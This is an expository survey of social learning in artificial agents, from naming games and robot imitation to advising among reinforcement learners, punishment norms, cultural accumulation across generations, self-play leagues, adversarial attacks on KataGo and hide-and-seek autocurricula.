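Learning from several teachers helps because their mistakes can cancel out. If each of five teachers has a given setting right with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.94. The benefit would be smaller if the teachers had all learned from the same agent and shared its mistakes.

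Bartoli and colleagues also tested what pupils should copy, in a simulated world where agents searched for food and reproduced when they had enough energy. Some pupils adopted the average of several teachers' connection strengths, but this was no better than not learning. Two networks with very different connections can behave alike, and their average may behave like neither. Other pupils copied the teachers' most common action in a sample of situations. When those situations came from the teachers' own lives, the best forager scored up to 2.71, compared with about 0.5 under the other methods.

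This was not a clear gain for the population, which settled at about 1,700 agents instead of 2,000. The comparison between using teachers' and pupils' experience is also uneven, because pupils who used their teachers' experience learned at birth. Those who used their own had to collect it first and learned only after about 2,000 time steps.

### How robots agree on a name

In these simulations, the world determines which behaviour is right, whereas any word can serve as a name as long as the other agents use it too. In *Interacting robot agents*, Steels proposed that robots and software agents could form a shared language without a central authority to define it, even while agents joined and left the group. He claimed only that this mechanism is a coherent possibility, not that human language began this way.

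In a naming game, agents build such a vocabulary in pairs. Suppose robots A and B can both see a red rock and a grey one. A round of the kind set out in *Emerging Artificial Societies Through Learning* (2006) goes as follows:

1. A chooses the red rock, finds a feature that distinguishes it from the grey one, and says the word it links most strongly with that feature, perhaps "bako".
2. B looks at the same scene, works out which rock the word most likely refers to, and responds, for example by moving towards it.
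3. Each robot judges whether the exchange succeeded.
4. Both adjust the score σ of the link they used. After a success, σ becomes 0.9σ + 0.1. After a failure, it becomes 0.9σ.

A score of 0.5 rises to 0.55 or falls to 0.45. Each robot also counts how often a word has occurred with a feature and uses this to estimate the probability P that the word refers to that feature. The strength of the link is σ + (1 − σ)P, where σ is the score. If P is 0.6, a link with a score of 0.1 has a strength of 0.64, and one with a score of 0.9 has a strength of 0.96. A newcomer can therefore start from what it has heard and rely more on its own successes later.

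The update makes σ a running average of how often the word has recently worked. Suppose 60% of the robots prefer "bako" for red, the rest prefer "timu", and hearers understand only the word they prefer. The score of "bako" then tends towards 0.6 and that of "timu" towards 0.4. Robots that have tried both switch to "bako", so it works even more often. This feedback strongly favours the majority word, whereas in the neutral copying model a word with a 60% share would have only a 60% chance of taking over.

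Every robot in this game both teaches and learns, and the group shares the resulting vocabulary. But the game assumes that both robots in a round can tell whether it succeeded, and that the speaker is trying to be understood.

### Real robots

In simulations of teaching, the experimenter decides how much noise to add, whereas real robots make copying errors of their own. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes more than ten years of experiments with e-pucks, small robots with two wheels and a low-resolution camera. Each robot alternated between performing dances, which were short sequences of movements, and watching another robot dance. The watcher had no access to the other robot's program, so it inferred the dance from changes in that robot's position and apparent size. It made mistakes when the light changed or a third robot came into view.

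In one run, a robot performed a triangle with sides of 15 cm and its partner miscopied it as an angular figure of eight. The next two copies happened to be accurate, so the figure of eight came to outnumber the triangle in the robots' memories. The robots chose dances at random, so it spread by chance. This is close to the neutral model, except that dances became easier to copy over time, because those that suited the robots' cameras and wheels survived copying more often. Cox and Adams' simulation similarly favoured variants that were easier to learn.

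Memory affected how stable these traditions were. Winfield and Blackmore report runs in which robots kept no dances, all of them, or only the five most recent. The five-dance memory produced the most stable population, with a few large families of related dances. In one such run, four robots started with a triangle and a square. At the end, 12 of the 20 dances in their memories formed a single family descended from the triangle. Forgetting may stabilise traditions by removing rare variants, though the robots had no task, so a stable tradition brought them no benefit.

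In other experiments, the robots learned a task by reinforcement. Those that could also imitate more experienced robots learned faster than those that learned alone, and copying errors sometimes sped up learning further. Robohub's *Noisy imitation speeds up group learning* describes how this happened with two robots that had each learned only part of a task. Occasionally one miscopied the other and happened to produce something better. An error can help only if the original leaves room for improvement, so this benefit should shrink as the robots become more skilled.

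Instead of watching each other, robots can also send each other their controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into movement. Heinerman, Rango and Eiben (2015), in *Evolution, Individual Learning, and Social Learning in a Swarm of Real Robots*, combined this with evolution in Thymio II robots. Each robot inherited its arrangement of sensors and learned its controller. Even a perfectly copied controller can cause errors, because it may not suit a robot with different sensors. According to Bartoli and colleagues, a later study by Heinerman and others with physical robots found that social learning reduced the time to reach the best solution.

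Robots can influence one another's learning without passing on any behaviour. Acerbi, Marocco and Nolfi had ten mobile robots learn to forage, and the number of robots nearby determined the strength of each robot's individual learning. Combined with selective reproduction, this simple rule outperformed both genetic evolution and individual learning alone.

### When evolution makes use of social information

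In most of these experiments, the designer made the agents copy and gave them something worth copying. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) instead let evolution determine whether agents used information about others. Between 30 and 70 agents searched an area for food among poisonous items. Each carried a beacon whose brightness reflected its energy, so other agents could see which ones were doing well.

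Some agents could sense only the nearest item, some could sense only the agent whose beacon looked brightest, and some could sense both. Charterton and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations of up to 120 generations each, and counted how often an agent reached a fixed level of foraging success. Agents that sensed only items succeeded most often, followed by those that sensed both. Agents with only social information almost never succeeded, and another 50 runs of 1,000 generations with such agents produced no successes.

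The task was too easy to show whether social information could help. In about a tenth of the successful runs with direct information, an agent reached the target in the first generation, before evolution had begun. Its network steered towards the nearest item, whether food or poison. Adding beacon information therefore only gave evolution more inputs to sort out. The beacon was also a poor guide, because it showed that another agent had eaten well but not where food was now. The agents could not learn during their lives, so the study has little bearing on populations with teachers. It does suggest that agents will not use social information if a simpler solution is available.

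Le raises a more general problem with earlier results. A population can stay open to learning because selection has stopped removing that openness, but researchers have often taken it as evidence that evolution favoured openness. To distinguish these two explanations, Le simulated populations of 1,000 and measured how an individual's fitness changed with each extra setting it left open to learning.

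In an unchanging environment, copying raised the final share of open settings from 17% to 33%, even though each open setting still lowered fitness, by 0.017 points with copying and 0.21 without, on a scale from 1 to 20. The effect was negative in all 132 runs without environmental change, however much agents relied on copying, so the increase does not appear to reflect selection for learning. In longer runs, each setting ended up either open in nearly all agents or fixed in nearly all of them. Chance would produce this pattern, whereas selection for partial openness would have kept some settings open in some agents and fixed in others.

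Selection favoured openness once the environment changed often enough. When learners relied fully on copying, this happened in all twelve runs if one setting's correct value changed in 5% of generations. When they gave copying 80% of the weight and guessed otherwise, the required rate was somewhere between 12% and 18% of generations. Without copying, populations lost the ability to reach the target before selection could favour openness. Le therefore calls social learning permissive, because it lets openness survive, while the changing environment makes selection favour it.

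The same caution applies to Bartoli and colleagues, who concluded that evolution favoured the ability to learn over inherited quality. Their populations began with about half of 500 settings open, and with good teachers they ended with about half open. Selection may instead have stopped acting on those settings. When copying became unreliable and pupils had only one teacher, the number of open settings fell to about ten, as expected if settings stay open only when this does little harm.

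Le also found that whether a population finds the target by copying can depend on which models its learners copy. When learners relied entirely on copying and each had one parent as its model, none of twelve populations found the target. With five models from the fittest tenth of the previous generation, ten of twelve did, because copying from a varying mixture of models produced new combinations. All these results come from a world in which only a perfect match with the target earns a reward. Le leaves open whether they hold where partial success also counts, as it does in most of the foraging tasks and games above.

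## Reinforcement learners that advise, imitate and punish one another

A reinforcement learner can test what another agent tells it by acting on it and seeing what reward it gets. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) examined how much such agents gain by sharing information, comparing hunter agents that shared it while learning with an equal number that learned separately.

The hunters chased randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter could see only a short distance and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for any other move. They all used Q-learning, so a hunter's policy depended on a table with a number for every move in every situation it could perceive.

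### Sharing sightings, experience and policies

Tan began with sightings. A scout that could not catch anything wandered at random and reported any prey it saw to a single hunter, which used the report when it saw no prey itself. The hunter needed fewer moves per capture with a scout, and the advantage grew with the distance the scout could see. When two hunters scouted for each other, the benefit also depended on how far they could see:

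| Hunters' range of sight | Moves per capture during training | Moves per capture after training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | More than without sharing | About the same |
| Middle | About the same | Fewer |
| Longest | Fewer | Fewer |

Short-sighted partners soon lost the prey they had reported, so the other hunter had no time to learn to catch up with it.

Tan then tested three ways for hunters to share what they had learned. Some pairs used and updated a single table. Others kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 moves. In the remaining pairs, a hunter that made a capture sent its partner a record of everything it had seen, done and earned on the way, which the partner replayed as if the experience were its own. All three methods sped up learning, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that any was better than the others. None improved the hunters' final performance, since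 a hunter could learn to catch prey alone if it practised for long enough. Hunters learned fastest from the records of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

Averaging works here because each entry means the same thing in both tables. Bartoli and colleagues gained nothing by averaging neural networks, whose connections do not correspond in this way.

The amount of data agents send depends on what they share. Suppose a hunter can see four squares in each direction. The nearest prey can be in any of 81 positions or out of sight, which makes 82 situations. With four possible moves in each, the table has 328 entries. A hunter that sends its whole table to a partner every 50 moves sends an average of about 6.6 entries per move, or about 33 if it does so every 10 moves. A hunter that shares its experience instead sends at most one short record per move. Records also work between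 hunters with different ranges of sight, which can't merge their tables but can still replay each other's captures.

In Tan's last experiments, two hunters had to close in together to capture prey. Hunters that could not see each other often chased different prey and failed. Letting each hunter see its partner helped, but it also enlarged the table. With the numbers above, it grows from 82 situations to 82 × 82 = 6,724, and with three partners to more than 45 million. These hunters learned slowly at first but later overtook those that could not see their partners. Hunters that also shared sightings started even more slowly and did best in the end. Information that speeds up learning in one task can therefore slow it down in another, at least for a while.

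### Advice under a budget

Tan's hunters had no limit on how much they could send. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor gave a trained teacher a fixed number of chances to advise a beginning student. The teacher watches the student and may name the action it would take in the student's place. The student takes that action and learns from the reward as usual. Because the advice is only the name of an action, the student can use a different learning method from the teacher, or even perceive the world differently.

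The teacher has to decide when to speak. Torrey and Taylor's importance score uses the teacher's own estimates Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow action a in state s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The teacher scores each situation by subtracting the lowest expected value among the available actions from the highest. In Pac-Man, one of the two test games, a player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Suppose the teacher expects 100 points from turning left in an empty corridor and 98 from turning right. The score is 2, and advice would make little difference. Next to a ghost, the two turns might be worth 100 and 10, which gives a score of 90. A teacher with a threshold of 50 would give advice next to the ghost but not in the corridor.

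The teacher can save more of its advice budget if the student announces its intended action, because the teacher can then advise only when the state is important and the student is about to make a mistake. If the student already gets 80% of important decisions right, the same budget covers five times as many of them. When the student can't announce its action, the teacher can try to predict it. Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice could have quite different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

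The score can overstate a student's need for help because it compares the best action with the worst, even if the student would never choose the worst. If two actions are worth 100 points and a third is worth nothing, the score is 100, but a student that has learned to avoid the third action needs no help. The score also depends on the teacher's estimates being right, which is less certain when the teacher is still learning.

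In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Felipe Leno da Silva and colleagues let every member of a team be both teacher and student. An agent was more likely to ask for advice in a situation it had rarely met. It was more likely to give advice in a situation it had met often, especially if its estimates of the value of different actions were far apart. This exchange improved learning in simulated robot football, although no agent was an expert. A beginner's advice can be bad, but the student sees the reward that follows and can lower its estimate of that action. A bad suggestion therefore does little harm beyond one wasted move, unless that move is disastrous.

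In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues replaced such fixed rules with agents that learned when to ask for advice, when to give it and what to recommend. The agents were rewarded for advice that improved a teammate's learning, so the best advice could differ from the action the adviser would take itself. This resembles opponent shaping in a cooperative setting, because the adviser chooses its advice for its effect on what another agent will learn. The agents learned faster than with earlier advising methods, and learned to coordinate in tasks where those methods failed.

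### Merging beliefs

Besides advising one another on what to do, agents can combine their beliefs about the world. In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026) studied how firmly two agents should agree after comparing beliefs. Their agents learn from evidence and from one another, without rewards.

Suppose robots are searching two sites for casualties. Each site either has casualties or does not, so the world can be in four states, and a robot's belief is the set of states it has not ruled out. From time to time a robot receives evidence about both sites, which is wrong about each site with probability ε. The robot drops any states that conflict with the evidence, unless that would leave none. Robots also meet in pairs, and both adopt the same merged belief.

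To merge beliefs B₁ and B₂, the robots calculate how much they overlap:

J = (number of states in both beliefs) / (number of states in at least one)

If J is greater than a threshold γ, they keep only the states that both consider possible. Otherwise they keep every state that either considers possible. Suppose one robot is sure only that site 1 has casualties, and the other is sure only that site 2 does. Of the three states that at least one robot considers possible, they share only the one in which both sites have casualties, so J = 1/3. With γ = 0, both become certain that there are casualties at both sites. With γ = 1/3, they keep all three states.

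The strict rule (γ = 0) reaches the answer faster if both robots are right. But in this model a robot stops collecting evidence once it is certain. If one of the two beliefs came from bad evidence, both robots become certain of something false, and neither will reconsider until it meets a robot that disagrees. The looser rule leaves them uncertain for longer, so they keep collecting evidence.

Liu and colleagues calculated which combinations of meeting rate and evidence rate make the correct consensus the only stable one. With perfect evidence, just over 70% of combinations did so under both the strict rule and a moderately loose one (γ between 1/3 and 1/2). When 30% of the evidence about each site was wrong, the share was about 30% under the strict rule and 50% under the looser one. In simulations with noisier evidence, some looseness also improved accuracy when 97% of agents began certain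 of a false belief.

These percentages describe the model's settings, not a real group's chances of getting the answer right. The benefit of looseness probably also depends on the rule that agents stop looking once they are certain. If they sometimes checked anyway, they would have less need to stay uncertain.

### Punishment as a training signal

An agent can also change what others learn by punishing some of their actions. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this with a berry-foraging game in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, moved around a small world and received four points for each berry. Berries were plentiful enough that the agents did not have to compete for them.

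One kind of berry was poisonous. It gave four points like any other, but a hundred time steps later it reduced the value of further berries to one point each. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had caused the loss, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Each agent could also fire a beam at a nearby agent, which lost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the others but not to itself, and an agent that shot a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Punishment still reduced the group's total score, since the target lost more than the shooter gained. But an agent that ate a poisonous berry could now lose points within a few steps instead of after a hundred.

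Agents learned to avoid the poison only in groups with a taboo. Once they had learned, these groups earned more than groups without a taboo, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The agents first stopped wasting points on shooting at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries.

In a third set of populations, Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry. The direct effect of this "silly rule" could only be to lose points, through punishment and forgone food. But for part of the training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the difference was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only in the fourth and fifth after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule therefore sped up learning, but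 there is no sign that it increased the groups' final earnings.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Agents chase and hit a violator in the same way whichever rule was broken, so practice with one rule helps them enforce another, but they must learn to avoid each berry separately. The harmless taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Better enforcement then makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Late in training, agents in populations with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents in populations with one.

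The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the extra taboo helped. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance. Agents also react to one another throughout training, so something else could have caused both the early punishment and the later avoidance.

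Köster and colleagues froze the agents' learning and put each in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to punish and slower to approach the poisonous berry than agents from populations with one, which confirms that individual agents had learned different things. More poisonous berries or dummy targets might provide the same practice, however, and a pointless rule may be an inefficient way to train enforcers.

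The experiment is about how a group learns to apply a rule it already has, because the designers chose the taboos, supplied the visible mark and rewarded agents for punishing. The agents did not need to know that the poison was harmful, and presumably would have learned to enforce a taboo on the most nourishing berry too.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn what their group disapproves of from a public record. The record shows every occasion on which one agent could have hit another with its beam, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in a given scene. Each agent also has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group.

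Suppose a few agents happen early on to hit others that are not doing their share. The classifiers learn the pattern, more agents start to punish free-riding, and the record then contains even more such punishments. In two tasks that tempted agents to leave the work to others, this feedback reduced free-riding and increased each agent's reward. But the feedback amplifies whatever pattern arises by chance, and Vinitsky and colleagues stress that a group can settle on a worse norm than it might have had.

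Public punishment is also more practical than several of the shaping methods described earlier because it doesn't require access to another agent's parameters or rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of cars that honk at bad driving. Any driver can hear a horn, and people can also honk to train the cars.

### Imitation without a rule to imitate

Imitation needs only an agent to watch, not one willing to give advice or punishment. In most of the teacher-pupil simulations above, though, the program adjusted the pupil to match its teacher. Kamal Ndousse and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), instead put learners in the same world as experts and rewarded the learners only for the task itself. The task was to visit several identical-looking goals in a hidden order.

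Reinforcement learners made little use of the experts unless they also had to predict what they would see next. Learners trained to make these predictions could then follow new experts in unfamiliar worlds. Cook and colleagues note that Ndousse's team also trained agents to perform reasonably well alone, by gradually increasing the share of episodes without an expert in steps the team chose by hand.

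Each of those learners watched an expert, but nobody went on to learn from the learner. Cook and colleagues wanted to know whether a series of such handovers could produce cultural accumulation, in which each generation starts from what the last had learned and adds to it. They set a demanding test. Let R be the reward an agent earns in new trials, T the experience in one lifetime, and G the number of generations. Accumulation succeeds if

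R(last of G generations, each with experience T) > R(one agent with experience G × T)

If each of five generations trains for 100,000 steps, for example, the fifth must do better than a single agent trained for 500,000 steps. Acerbi and Nolfi did not make this comparison for their ten generations of foragers.

### Two kinds of generation

In the in-context learning version of Cook and colleagues' experiment, a generation lasts one episode of several trials. Agents first need to learn how to learn from others, so each trains alongside an oracle, an artificial expert that can see the hidden answer. Two features of this training keep the agent from simply following the oracle.

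The first is that the oracle gradually disappears. In trial k of K, counting from zero, the learner can see it at any given moment with probability

1 − k/(K − 1)

With four trials, the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the learner must do the last trial alone. The second is that the oracle makes mistakes. Cook and colleagues corrupted its information so that it still acted purposefully but was sometimes wrong, giving the learner a reason to explore and check.

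They then froze the learners' parameters and put them in new worlds without the oracle. Each generation started with an empty memory and watched an elder from the previous generation. Like the oracle, the elder became visible less and less often. The program restored the elder's memory to its state at the start of its last trial, so the young agents saw it repeat its final, independent performance, including anything it had learned beyond what its own elder knew.

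In the in-weights version, a generation lasts for a whole training run, during which the elder gradually fades from view. The learning rule doesn't reward the agent for resembling the elder, so the agent can watch or ignore it, depending on which earns more reward. In distillation, by contrast, a student trains directly on a teacher's outputs.

Cook and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks:

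| Task | In-context generations | In-weights generations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: discover a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits | Beat single-lifetime learners and even the flawed oracles they had trained with | After one handover, beat a single lifetime as long as five generations |
| Navigation: find the right order of goals on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only 3 × 3 squares ahead | Beat single-lifetime learners | Beat a single lifetime as long as four generations |
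| Route: visit every city by a short path when the cities' positions are hidden | Routes became shorter over the generations and beat the one baseline shown | After two generations, beat a single lifetime as long as five, then improved little |

In the memory task, agents that had trained with a very accurate oracle accumulated less over the generations than agents that had trained with a flawed one. They relied on watching and had not learned to explore enough. In ordinary imitation learning, by contrast, better demonstrations produce better pupils. A very poor oracle did not work well either, because agents had no reason to watch it. The best oracle for the navigation task was also imperfect, but more accurate than the best one for the memory task. Cook and colleagues think this is because a navigating agent has to find and follow another agent before it can learn from it. Performance in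 navigation still usually fell slightly in the last trial or two, when the elder was mostly or completely out of sight.

### What the comparison with a single lifetime leaves out

To explain why several short lives are better than one long one in the in-weights version, Cook and colleagues point to primacy bias, the tendency of a neural network to settle on a solution that suits its earliest experience and then stop improving. Each new generation starts with a fresh network but can still observe what the previous one learned.

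They tested this by resetting the last two layers of a single learner's network during training. The resets helped even when the learner had no elder to watch, so part of the advantage of generations comes from avoiding a problem with long training runs that simpler methods can also fix. But agents with both elders and resets did better than agents with only one, so the elders contributed something that resets did not.

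The equal-experience test also counts only one agent per generation. Each generation had between three and eight members learning in parallel worlds, so the population used several times more experience than the single learner in the formula. In the navigation and route tasks, the program picked the member with the best final performance as the next elder. If performance varied by chance along a bell curve, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight about 1.4. This selection gives each generation a better elder to watch even when no agent has learned from its predecessors.

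The memory task relied less on this selection because learners could see the entire previous generation. In the in-context version, however, the program sorted the elders by performance, so a learner only had to discover which position to watch. In the in-weights version, learners had to find out from experience whom to follow. This is closer to the problem that Boyd and Richerson's followers study, in which people have to judge for themselves whom to copy.

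The comparison is also less complete in the route task with in-context generations. The learner trained on episodes as long as all the generations together made no meaningful progress, so Cook and colleagues could show only a baseline trained on shorter episodes. The generations outperformed that baseline, which shows that the elders helped, but a learner trained with a better method for long episodes might have done as well.

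The researchers therefore designed much of the process by hand: the oracle with its hidden information, the amount of noise, the fading schedule, when one generation replaced the next and, in most cases, the choice of elder. Within this arrangement, the agents learned how much to imitate. Only the elders influenced the young, since the elders were frozen and could not see them. Cook and colleagues suggest that future agents could decide for themselves when to learn from others, as the strongest entries in Rendell's tournament did by following rules.

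### How an expert's map of the world can spread

An agent that follows an expert may learn more than the expert's behaviour. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) asked whether a learner can come to share an expert's model of the world without inferring what the expert knows or wants. Psychologists often assume that this requires such inference, which takes a lot of computation.

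Each simulated world was a 10 × 10 grid with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. A learner lost one point for any move that didn't reach a special square. It spent ten episodes with an expert that had already practised in the same world for 120 episodes, then ten episodes alone. Keßler and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of their three experiments.

Some learners were model-free, which means that they kept only a table of estimated rewards, as Tan's hunters did. Others were model-based. They also learned a map, in the form of the probability that each move would lead from one square to another, and used it to rehearse moves they had made before. Both kinds could use the expert in one of two simple ways:

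- Under decision biasing, the learner sometimes chose whichever move brought it closer to the expert. This affected where it went but not directly what it believed.
- Under value shaping, the learner added a bonus κ to its own estimate Q(s, a) whenever it saw the expert take action a in square s. It then treated that action as more valuable whenever it reached the same square.

While the expert was present, every social learner did better than the learners without one, and those that used value shaping matched the expert. The value-shaping learners maintained their performance after the expert left. Model-free learners that had only moved towards the expert then did worse than model-free learners that had never seen one, because they had good estimates only along the expert's path and no model of the environment from which to work out the rest. Model-based learners that had moved towards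 the expert continued to improve after it left and eventually overtook the learners that used value shaping.

The model-based social learners also ended with maps more like the expert's than those of model-based learners that had practised alone, especially near the rewards. The expert never sent them a map, but following the expert took them to the important squares, where they could observe which moves worked. Rehearsal then spread what they had learned to the surrounding squares. Charterton and colleagues' foragers could not learn during their lives, so they could not gain this kind of knowledge from another agent's position.

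To test whether this knowledge was flexible, Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards after the expert left. Performance fell at first for all learners except the model-free ones that had never seen an expert, and it fell most for the model-free learners that had only moved towards the expert. Value shaping also had a drawback, because its bonuses could now favour the wrong square. All the model-based learners recovered. When the researchers moved the starting squares instead, the model-based social learners kept their advantage over model-based learners without an expert.

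A learner that gets its map in this way should also inherit gaps in the expert's experience. If the expert never visits part of the world, its followers have less reason to go there. False beliefs should spread less easily than gaps because the learner records the results of its own moves, though a bonus for a bad action could mislead it for some time.

The walls never moved in these simulations, so the results do not show whether the learners could have adapted to a changed layout. Keßler and colleagues also did not test a learner that tries to infer the expert's goals and beliefs. Such a learner might need fewer demonstrations, or might recognise sooner that an expert is seeking something the learner does not want, though here both always wanted the same rewards.

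## Reinforcement learners that set one another's tasks by competing

An expert can pass on only what it already knows, but two beginners that compete can both gain skills neither had at the start, because each improvement by one gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues hypothesize more generally that in some groups of learners, solving one social task creates the next, so nobody has to design the tasks by hand.

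"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" defines a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. When an opponent changes its strategy, a learner's old behaviour earns less, so the learner tries something else to get more reward, even without any built-in curiosity. Cooperation can have the same effect. If members of a group overuse a shared pasture, they may solve the problem by punishing those who take too much. But this creates a new problem, because each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

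Leibo and colleagues suggest that whether the challenges grow harder or only cycle depends partly on the game. Learners in a game with few strategies tend to settle at a Nash equilibrium, while chess and Go have so many strategies that learners keep finding new ones. Growth also depends on memory, so successful systems train against many varied past opponents. Some forgetting is harmless, as when AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play, rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations. Leibo and colleagues think that people escaped such cycles because human culture has an exceptionally long memory. These are conjectures from examples, and they do not provide a way to predict whether a given game will produce growth or a cycle.

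### Self-play and leagues

In modern self-play, a single network often plays both sides:

1. The network sees the position and a label for the side it is playing, and chooses a move. It then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
2. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side gets −1.
3. The training program makes the winner's moves more likely in similar positions and the loser's moves less likely.
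4. The updated network plays both sides of the next games.

The opponent learns whatever the network learns, so the network wins about half its games at every level of skill. But it only faces opponents that play as it does. Adding saved earlier versions of the network widens the range of opponents, but none of them were trained to find the current network's weaknesses.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, addressed this with specialised opponents. StarCraft players see only part of the map, and self-play alone did not produce strong agents there, according to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). AlphaStar first learned from records of human games. It then trained in a league, a growing collection of agents and their saved copies. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024)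 describe three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Plays against | Learning starts over |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and everyone in the league | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current and earlier main agents | Whenever a copy of it joins the league |
| League exploiter | Everyone in the league | Sometimes, when a copy joins |

Once a main exploiter has found a weakness, its saved copy stays in the league, so the main agent has to learn to beat it and remain able to do so. The exploiter then starts again, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. The league also chooses opponents by how often they win, so the main agent can play more games against those it struggles to beat. The main agents reached grandmaster, the top rank for human players.

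### Strong players with blind spots

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained to beat it found a type of position that KataGo badly misjudged. The weakness persisted even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the program's strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

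Self-play probably missed the weakness because both players shared it. A copy of KataGo that misjudges a position has no incentive to steer the game towards it, so the mistake leads to a loss in few training games. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to expose this kind of weakness.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attackers' games to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the December 2023 version, and an attacker given some further training beat it in 65% of games. The developers added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, but another retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now used sixteen times as much search. Both win rates were lower than the original attack's against an undefended version, so the repairs made the weakness harder to exploit but did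 not remove it.

The attackers had an advantage in these tests because they could train against a version of KataGo that had stopped learning. Nolfi and Floreano's robot champions were also easy to beat once they stopped evolving. The Go results therefore don't show how KataGo would do if it could keep adapting during the attack. But people usually use trained programs in a fixed form, and a record of beating every ordinary opponent is weak evidence of how such a program will do against one that has trained against it.

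### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

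A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. They earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp, but six strategies appeared in turn:

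| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
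| 6 | Hiders lock every box and ramp before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The two later strategies depended on an oversight in the simulation, which let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

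The sequence needed a lot of experience and favourable conditions. In one timed test, the standard set-up took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. Training never reached that stage when each update used a quarter as much data or less. During training, the network that estimated future rewards received information about the whole world, including what the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues withheld this extra information, the agents did not get past the third stage with the same amount of computing. Less varied worlds also produced fewer stages. Only four appeared without walls, and only two appeared when one hider played one seeker without walls.

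As with Sims's creatures, Baker and colleagues could not tell from the agents' scores whether they were improving, so they continued training them on five new tasks. They compared them with agents starting from scratch and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups at three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping track of boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object, much as they had in the game, and they learned it slightly more slowly than the agents starting from scratch but reached the same final score.

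Agents from later stages remembered their starting point better, and those from the sixth stage did 20% better than those from the first. But agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well in the building tasks as agents from the sixth. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill to build shelters but could not use it in other settings without much more practice. There is only weak evidence that the game made the agents better at building in general.

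### Farming, and whether the challenges keep growing

Baker and colleagues thought their game would probably not produce a seventh strategy. One response is to build a world in which agents can change more of their surroundings. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated a 30 by 30 grid with summers and winters. A nourishing crop grew on the grid, but a useless weed tended to crowd it out. A less nourishing wild food appeared at random. Agents could carry water and seeds, and remove or harvest plants. Each learned separately to increase its own reward.

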